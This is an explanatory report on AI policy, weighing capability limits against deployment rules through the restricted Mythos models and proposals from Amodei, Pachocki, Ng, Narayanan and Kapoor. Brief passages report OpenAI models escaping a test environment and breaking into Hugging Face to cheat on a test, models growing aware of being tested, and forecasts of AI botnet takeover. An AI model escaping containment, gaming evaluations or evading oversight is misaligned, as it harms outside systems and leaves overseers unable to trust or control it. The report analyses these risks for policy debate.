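# Public concern about restricted AI models as a basis for regulating capability rather than deployment

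## What a restricted model is, and what capability and deployment rules control

A restricted AI model is one that its developer withholds from the public, or offers only to selected users, citing danger. The term applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached. Since April 2026 several companies have restricted models this way, and their warnings have fed a dispute over what the law should control. Some people want it to control what AI models can do, which means limits on building them, while others want it to cover how companies make models available and what customers do with them. Those who favour limits on building often point to public alarm, much of which is based on the companies' own claims.

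### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The dispute became urgent on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a language model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. The reason was the model's skill at computer security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, meaning code that turns a flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

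Access went instead to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, used as the unit for billing). Mint put this at five times the price of Opus, the model's predecessor. Access soon extended beyond the published list. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, counted the US National Security Agency among the users, along with four large banks that reportedly got access at the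 urging of American officials.

The partners accepted terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, describes automated monitors that checked for misuse, from writing computer worms to ordinary searches for flaws. Anthropic chose not to block any exchange based on those monitors, so that trusted defenders could work freely. Confidentiality agreements at first kept partners from sharing what they learned about threats, but according to Urwin, those terms were loosened in May.

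Two details in the system card bear on the legal question. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for severe risks, did not require the restriction, so the decision was discretionary. Its staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's systems.

The restriction has since become a standing arrangement. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before gaining access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Fable 5 passed most questions on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to an older and weaker model, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same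 underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). Both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of the Preview. By November the restricted model had reached version 5.2 and cost $8 and $40.

Other developers have taken similar steps. OpenAI gave a cybersecurity version of its GPT-5.4 model to only a few organisations, and on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

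### Capability, deployment and marginal risk

A model that finds flaws in a program's code can help a maintainer repair the program or an intruder break into it. Anthropic's researchers did not set out to train Claude Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes that skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the same gains made the model better at patching flaws. A legislator would therefore have trouble forbidding the harmful capability without also restricting the useful one.

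Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it that way. Deployment is making a model available for use, whether inside the company, to selected customers, to the public or as a download. The two can vary separately. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as one underlying model. They therefore have the same capability, but differ in who may use them and in the safeguards, such as refusals, filters and user checks, meant to keep users from getting dangerous answers. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the public version's safeguards. Testing only the public version would therefore slightly understate what the model can do on these tasks, and could understate it badly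 in cybersecurity, where the filters block far more.

The harm a model adds, called its marginal risk, depends on both its capability and what people could already do with existing tools. For the flaw-finding model, marginal risk is the harm attackers would do with it minus the harm they would do anyway. Attackers found flaws long before language models existed, using their own skill and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and wait for a crash.

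One of Anthropic's experiments shows how hard it is to infer harm from a gain in capability. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. The gain is large, but it is weaker evidence of harm because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired the flaws in the next version. Anthropic also acknowledges that the test left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would have to get past.

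The answer also depends on who uses the model and how soon other companies have similar ones. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a complete one in the morning. Novices like these presumably gain more from the model than a state agency that already employs specialists. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, the marginal risk of any single model will fall even as the total danger rises, because attackers refused by one company will go to another.

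The natural baseline for a law on release is the tools people can already obtain. A law on building needs a wider baseline that also includes what developers outside the law's reach would build anyway.

### Where each kind of rule takes hold

A capability rule restricts or sets conditions on building a model once it can do certain things or passes some proxy for ability. The usual proxy is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders as a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Developing such a system would be an offence even if no one released it.

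Deployment rules govern the release or use of models, but not their development. A release rule determines who may get a model, on what terms and with what safeguards, while a use rule determines what people may do with it. After the June launch, the US government imposed a release rule through an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's contracts contain private versions of both kinds of rule. The vetting of partners controls release, and a clause limiting them to cybersecurity controls use.

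The table follows a model through five stages, with the Mythos family as the example.

| Stage | Mythos family | Capability rule | Release rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic builds Mythos Preview | Main point of control: the state can forbid the work, license it or set conditions | No hold, since there is no model to hand over | No hold, since nobody is using the model |
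| Internal deployment | Staff use an early version from 24 February 2026 | Can set conditions on keeping or improving the model, such as protection against theft | No hold, unless the law counts the developer's own staff as recipients | Can limit what staff do, for instance using the model to build its successor |
| Selected customers | Project Glasswing, from 7 April | Earlier conditions continue | Can set who qualifies and what security they need | Can confine customers to tasks such as defence |
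| General release | Fable 5, from 9 June | Earlier conditions continue | Can demand safeguards or approval before launch | Can ban harmful uses for everyone |
| Open weights (a model published for download) | No example | Too late for this model | Last chance to act is before publication, because the developer cannot recall the files | Still binds users, who can remove the safeguards |

The first two rows show why some people find deployment rules insufficient. A developer can train a model and use it for months without releasing it, and harm can occur in that time. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, two of its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, to cheat on the test. A rule about customers would not have applied. The bottom row shows a different problem, which affects use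 rules in particular. Once anyone can download a model, the authorities have to find and punish misusers one at a time.

Pre-release approval combines capability and deployment rules. A developer must test what its model can do, and the result determines whether the model may go on the market. The European Union's arrangements come close to this, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Training compute is the main criterion for which models fall under the strictest duties. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice must complete a risk assessment two weeks before they place such a model on the European market, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

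A hybrid such as pre-release approval can be mistaken for a capability rule because both require measuring a model's ability, but they differ in what happens when a model fails. Under a capability rule, the developer may have to stop training the model or abandon it. Under pre-release approval, the developer keeps the model and staff can go on using it. A company that never seeks a general release may not face the test, and CMS questioned whether the EU had any authority over Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

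### From a company's warning to a law

The case for turning public alarm into capability rules rests on an inference with three steps:

1. A company says that its model is dangerous.
2. The public becomes concerned.
3. The law should therefore control capability.

A recent episode followed the same course, with employees in the company's role. Writing for the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reported a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Politicians and activists responded at once but did not agree on a remedy. In the reactions IBTimes UK collected, Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued against releasing technology that nobody can control, which implies a release rule. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo told the companies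 to "Pull the plug", which goes further than any release rule. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak directly to the public and called for oversight of the laboratories. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the insiders were also split, debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones at all.

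Each step can fail on its own. The company's claim may be false, exaggerated or impossible to check. Mint pointed out that Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests and stood to gain from a reputation for brilliance, but concluded that the warning still deserved to be taken seriously. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues published their findings, so they withheld the details and conceded that outsiders would find some claims difficult to verify. British government testers have since confirmed part of Anthropic's claim. After a similar warning about GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released the model later that year.

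Public concern may have little to do with the evidence for the claim. In a BBC interview quoted by TechSpot, the Canadian finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, explained the worry about Mythos by calling it "the unknown, unknown". Such worry is reasonable when people lack information, but it does not show how large the danger is. People may also be anxious about AI for other reasons, such as their jobs, and would then stay anxious even if the company withdrew its warning.

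Even if the claim is true and the public is right to worry, it does not follow that the law should control capability. Urwin reports that Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in one release of Firefox. A ban on building such models would have prevented those repairs along with the attacks. A release rule might keep most of the benefit, but whether it would also stop most of the harm depends on thefts, leaks, rival developers and what happens inside the laboratories.

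These failures would defeat the argument that public alarm justifies capability rules, but they would not show that the rules are unjustified. Independent tests could justify them even if every company kept silent and nobody outside the field was alarmed.

Four disputed points decide how much of that argument survives:

- what public concern shows, and what weight lawmakers should give it;
- how far outsiders can trust a company's warning about its own model;
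- whether limiting release limits harm;
- whether anyone can measure capability well enough for a law to depend on the result.

The question of measurement matters even to people who reject capability rules, because pre-release approval depends on the same tests.

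## The case for regulating capability

Supporters of capability rules argue that a law tied to release takes effect too late to stop some harms. Their argument has four premises: some harms can begin before release, some releases cannot be undone, safeguards can fail, and the developer is best placed to prevent harm.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is an early statement of the argument. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and that a model's abilities are hard to contain once it exists. It proposes that governments set safety standards for frontier developers, require registration and reporting so that officials can see what is being built, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Most of the standards it first suggests apply at or after deployment, such as a risk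 assessment before launch and monitoring afterwards, so the plan is closer to what this report calls pre-release approval than to a limit on training. Later writers proposed controls that apply at earlier stages.

### Why release may be too late

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even deployed it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) calls this untenable when the model could cause serious harm or be stolen. The risk of theft exists whether or not the developer plans a release. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders. Security has improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic has found and fixed more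 than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That figure reflects both the company's effort and how much it had to fix.

Harm can also come from the developer's own use of a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives this as his main reason for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build a more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. This can all happen inside one company. By the time the company asked for permission to release a model, its staff might have used it to make a stronger one.

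His other reason is that unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. He concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast comes from a party to the dispute, and the attack itself supports only the weaker claim that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

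The premise that some releases cannot be undone applies fully to open weights but only partly to other models. In June, Amodei was asking for a rule on releases, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his view that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". A release can be reversed when the model runs on the company's own servers, as the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that same month, but nobody can reverse the download or theft of a model's weights.

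Safeguards may fail because users get round them or because the developer cannot tell what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more worried about the second problem. He expects today's methods of checking whether a model pursues its intended goals to work less well as models become more aware of being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects the next generation to gain abilities that OpenAI cannot predict and may not be testing for. If he is right, developers will sometimes have no filter for a dangerous ability because they do not know the model has it.

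Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to decisions that can prevent harm and that only a developer can make: how carefully to train a model, how closely to look inside it, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. Neither a customer nor a victim can do any of this. Belfield adds that regulating developers is practical because officials can find them. Training a frontier model takes months and a huge, visible data centre, so regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, each of which trains such a model once or twice a year. He admits that his case weakens if better algorithms let smaller groups catch up, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

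The premises support different kinds of rules. A strict release rule could deal with irreversible releases by forbidding open weights, and with weak safeguards by keeping a model off the market until they improve. Only harm before release requires the law to regulate what a company does internally. Even then, a limit on internal use could slow recursive self-improvement without restricting training. Only model theft and training accidents are reasons to control the building of a model, and strict security rules might be enough to deal with theft. The case for acting before release is therefore stronger than the case for forbidding a company to train a model.

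### Conditions, speed limits, pauses and bans

People who accept the premises still disagree about how much to restrict. Their proposals take four forms, which press reports often run together under the word "slowdown":

- a condition, which developers must meet before they train a more capable model;
- a limit on the rate of progress, which makes developers wait or go more slowly but lets them continue;
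- a pause, which stops the training of stronger models for a time;
- a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Belfield proposes a condition on frontier training runs. A developer would first notify the government of a planned run, and later would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear power station does. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a milder measure for Britain, a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Britain had until then relied on existing regulators to govern AI where people use it.

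Pachocki's "common limits" are also a condition. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposes to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. To calculate it, a developer takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

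L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

L is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity is e to the power of L, so GPT-3.5 would be as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, although nobody could have known beforehand that those abilities would appear at that score.

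Pachocki wants "a first limit on development", along with a statement of what developers must achieve before they pass it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers can track log-perplexity during training, so in principle they could stop before crossing the limit. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say who would verify compliance.

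Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader limit on how far AI may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they argued that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limit could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Both OpenAI proposals rely on agreement between companies, so they would become capability rules only if a legislature adopted them.

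Amodei's "pacing" would mainly limit the rate of progress. In a September essay, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, coordinating among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he outlined a law with five principles. The most specific would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

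The outline would also let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, though Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power. The outline would also require risk assessments when a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and independent tests in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.

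Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. Gaining that much time would take between 4 and 12 of the 60- to 90-day waits, even if each one delayed the whole field by its full length. Anthropic has taken smaller steps itself. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company also postponed the internal deployment of an advanced model.

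The September essay quickly won support, but its supporters meant different things by it. Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also endorsed it but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead limit release by withholding new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Pachocki had gone further a week earlier, calling for caution about development itself in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer", in a passage quoted by The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

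In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, but he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei never addresses the most important case, which is whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.

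Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If people learned to control such a system, a ban worded this way would no longer cover it, but a ban on any AI that exceeds human ability would. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, but this commits them to stopping only if control proves impossible.

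### Who sets the limit, and what public concern adds

Under each of these proposals, someone has to decide where unacceptable danger begins. ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that companies should not set their own danger limits. Whether or not Amodei or Altman is sincere, someone who profits from building a model has a reason to set its limit too high, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no vote in the company.

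*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises the same problem by asking whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Voluntary openness also appears to have limits. The evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had nearly doubled in a year, but the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

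Amodei accepts part of this argument. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants a public agency to choose the thresholds. ControlAI and OpenAI are further apart. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and name no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement.

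ControlAI's argument is persuasive about who should decide, but a public authority with full power to set limits on danger could still choose to regulate only release. To justify regulating capability, ControlAI also needs the premise that serious harm can begin before release.

Belfield's case for regulating capability does not depend on public concern. He describes a regime driven by governments' fears for national security, and he bases his argument on how developers train models and how thieves might steal them. The case in *Frontier AI Regulation* does not depend on public concern either. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are also technical, although he adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public debate.

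Casar and ControlAI are asking elected governments to overrule the companies, and they treat public concern as the democratic authority for doing so. Altman also appeals to the public, writing that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote that people around the world should choose the bounds of AI systems democratically. They admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported, and their 2026 proposal still lacks one.

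Appealing to democratic authority is reasonable when deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit, because experts have no special claim to make that decision. But whether a particular model can break into a bank is a factual question that a poll cannot settle.

### The objection from lost benefits

A limit on building models also delays their benefits. Mozilla's Firefox repairs are a small example. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If his forecast is right, some people would die because of a delay of a year or two.

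Supporters usually reply that slowing down postpones the benefits of AI without abandoning them. Existing models would stay on the market, and researchers could keep using them. Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, and Belfield's compute threshold would exempt smaller training runs. Supporters also argue that building carefully protects the benefits, because a catastrophe would destroy many of them.

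The reply succeeds if the expected harm a rule prevents is greater than the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a rule delays progress by D years, each year of delay loses benefits worth B, and the rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe with harm C by Δp. The rule is worth having if Δp × C is greater than D × B. Even a modest reduction in risk could justify a delay of 60 days, but a pause of several years needs a much larger reduction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of Δp, so the reply works best for conditions and short waits.

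The argument also works less well for a limit based on a single measure such as perplexity. OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing mathematical questions after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76. Barring models that scored below 0.8 would have held back those results along with the new skill at cyberattacks.

A permanent ban would give up the benefits of AI above the forbidden level rather than delay them. Its supporters therefore need to argue either that AI below that level can deliver most of what people want from AI, or that no benefit justifies the danger. The first claim may turn out to be true of medicine, but it is hard to test in advance.

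### The objection from rivals

Companies and countries both fear that if they hold back, rivals that don't will gain an advantage. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not know whether others were following comparable standards. Among domestic developers, a rule that binds them all removes most of that disadvantage. Amodei hopes to start with voluntary standards because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

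Foreign rivals are harder to deal with because American law does not bind Chinese laboratories. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei shares some of Trump's worry and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

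Amodei replies that the United States has time for some delay. He estimates that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he would protect that lead with controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres and stronger defences against theft. He also wants to curb unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the more a slowdown in American development will slow China too. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would advance the frontier far by itself.

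On Amodei's own figures, the reply supports little more than a short delay. If Chinese developers kept their pace, each delay of two or three months would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, so two to six delays would eliminate it. The extra year or two that he hopes to gain is at least as long as the whole lead, so he needs China either to slow down as well or to depend heavily on American technology.

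Belfield would use that dependence to bring other countries into an agreement that let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Only one to three companies handle some steps in the supply chain for those chips, which gives their host countries bargaining power. But excluded countries would have a strong reason to build their own chips, and Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to establish.

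## The case for regulating deployment, and for testing before legislating

Many people who oppose capability rules still want governments to act on AI. Some would regulate release and use, because they think harm depends mainly on what people do with a model. Others would first give governments the means to find out what models can do, and delay most restrictions until officials know more. The two positions are compatible, and several writers hold parts of both.

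### Why harm depends on context

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng (2023) compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender. The bigger motor can do more damage, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate weapons and medical devices but not motors. Ng wants them to regulate AI products the same way, such as lending software and self-driving cars, but not the models inside them. He rejects training compute as a measure of risk for the same reason he rejects horsepower. He proposes that a company's duties grow with the stakes of its product and the number of people it reaches, so a chat service with 100 million users would have to disclose more than a research project with 100 users. In *Keep Open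 Source Free*, a letter from the same year, he sided with France and Germany against parts of the draft EU AI Act that would burden companies for building general-purpose models.

The motor analogy is weaker for models that can do more of the work themselves. Someone who wants to turn a motor into a weapon has to build the rest of the weapon, but Mythos Preview gave novices a complete exploit.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker emails a victim a link to a malicious website. The email may otherwise be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the attacker never shows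 the website to the model. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology and propaganda. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. In research they cite, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material, which they want the model itself to refuse to produce.

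The argument also applies to exploits. A maintainer and an intruder may send a model the same code with the same request, and nothing in the code shows which of them is asking. Fable 5's filters therefore hinder the maintainer as much as the intruder. Project Glasswing supplies the missing context by checking who the user is. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning counts against relying on filters, but it somewhat supports a release rule that vets users.

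Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, can work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with many of their points but thinks developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and he objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of his point by allowing exceptions.

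Their conclusions about particular dangers can also change. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws came two years before Mythos. They also wanted testers to watch for models that could automate a whole cyberattack, so that defenders could prepare.

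### The burden on lawful users

A limit on building models would prevent repairs like Mozilla's. The security specialist Bruce Schneier expects criminals and spies to use Mythos's abilities too, but points out that repairs last, because no attacker can use a flaw Mozilla has already fixed (*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier on Security).

Saxe makes the same case from history in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. People feared strong encryption in the 1990s, and have also feared security tools such as fuzzers and Metasploit, a kit of ready-made exploits. He says the argument that such tools help defenders won each time because it was correct. But Metasploit users still have to learn something about breaking into computers. A model that does the work itself helps novices more, so the history is an imperfect guide.

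Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more concerned about how governments react to progress. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he accepts that models like Mythos could let an amateur launch a large cyberattack. But he argues that if the Trump administration drops its light-touch policy whenever the technology improves, it never had a policy, and each stronger model would bring harsher rules. He points out that 30 years ago no legislator foresaw what online commerce would become, and he thinks strict early rules for the internet would have been disastrous.

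Londono gives a good reason not to base rules on alarm, since every advance may cause alarm. But some responses to an advance may still be justified. Legislators could address his objection by deciding beforehand which test results would call for which restrictions.

Ng also distrusts alarm. He names several groups that gain from it: large companies that want licensing rules to keep out competitors, charities that raise money to fight imagined dangers, and individuals who earn attention and speaking fees. He adds that people tend to overweight very small probabilities. He would rather have experts list the steps that lead to a catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. For three steps, the full calculation is:

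P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Ng's example is human extinction caused by a rogue AI within 100 years. He estimates a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to achieve that goal. Multiplying these gives a chance of 1 in 10 million.

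He calls these figures hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the last two, which have to be estimated as if the first step had already happened. An AI that had got past its developer's checks might well get past other people's too. If the last two figures were 50% each, the product would be 1 in 4,000. The method is still useful because people who use it have to say which step they disagree about.

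### Criminals, downloads and internal use

Supporters of use rules can argue that the law should bind the businesses that criminals depend on, since a criminal who ignores the law against hacking will also ignore a law against hacking with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argue that an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account can judge the user's purpose better than a filter that judges each request as it arrives. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some attackers. In 2024, however, developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

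This reply fails for open weights when the user runs the model on a private machine, because no host can watch the account. Supporters of deployment rules must then choose between a rule that applies before release and better defences against whatever people download. Ng chooses openness because he expects defenders to benefit more than attackers when flaws become easier to find. He sees a risk where attacker and defender are unequal, for instance if a foreign state used advanced AI against a regional bank, and wants the government to help such targets defend themselves.

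Some defences also take much longer to build than others. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that a few weeks of private access to Mythos may have been enough for software companies to find and repair flaws, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. Relying on defences is therefore more reasonable for software than for biology.

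Ng replies that making a bioweapon would stay difficult even with AI's advice, just as winning an Olympic medal would. He also expects an early warning, because drug companies could create many cures cheaply before a terrorist could create a pathogen. That warning would help only if it left enough time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that the laboratory work is the hard part, though they admit that AI might help with it.

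Both arguments have a bigger gap in how they treat harm from models that only the developer uses. Ng counts a model as mere technology while it is in a company's data centre and has no outside users, which was true of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse by people and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. A rule on use could fill the gap if it covered developers' use of their own models.

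Britain put this approach into practice by relying on existing regulators. The government wrote in a 2022 paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", although it had already admitted that separate regulators might overlap or contradict each other, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. After ChatGPT appeared later that year, worry grew that the approach was insufficient, but growing worry is weaker evidence against regulating use than a recorded failure would be. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the strongest models but had not done so by mid-2025.

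### Disclosure, testing and audits

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), former White House adviser Dean Ball argues against three simpler policies. He considers models like Mythos both weapons and the next important kind of software. He argues that if the government nationalised the developers, they could lose foreign investment and many foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. A licensing agency like the one that approves drugs would have to understand too many kinds of risk and would face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. Ball also thinks leaving AI alone is unlikely to work, although that approach succeeded with earlier software.

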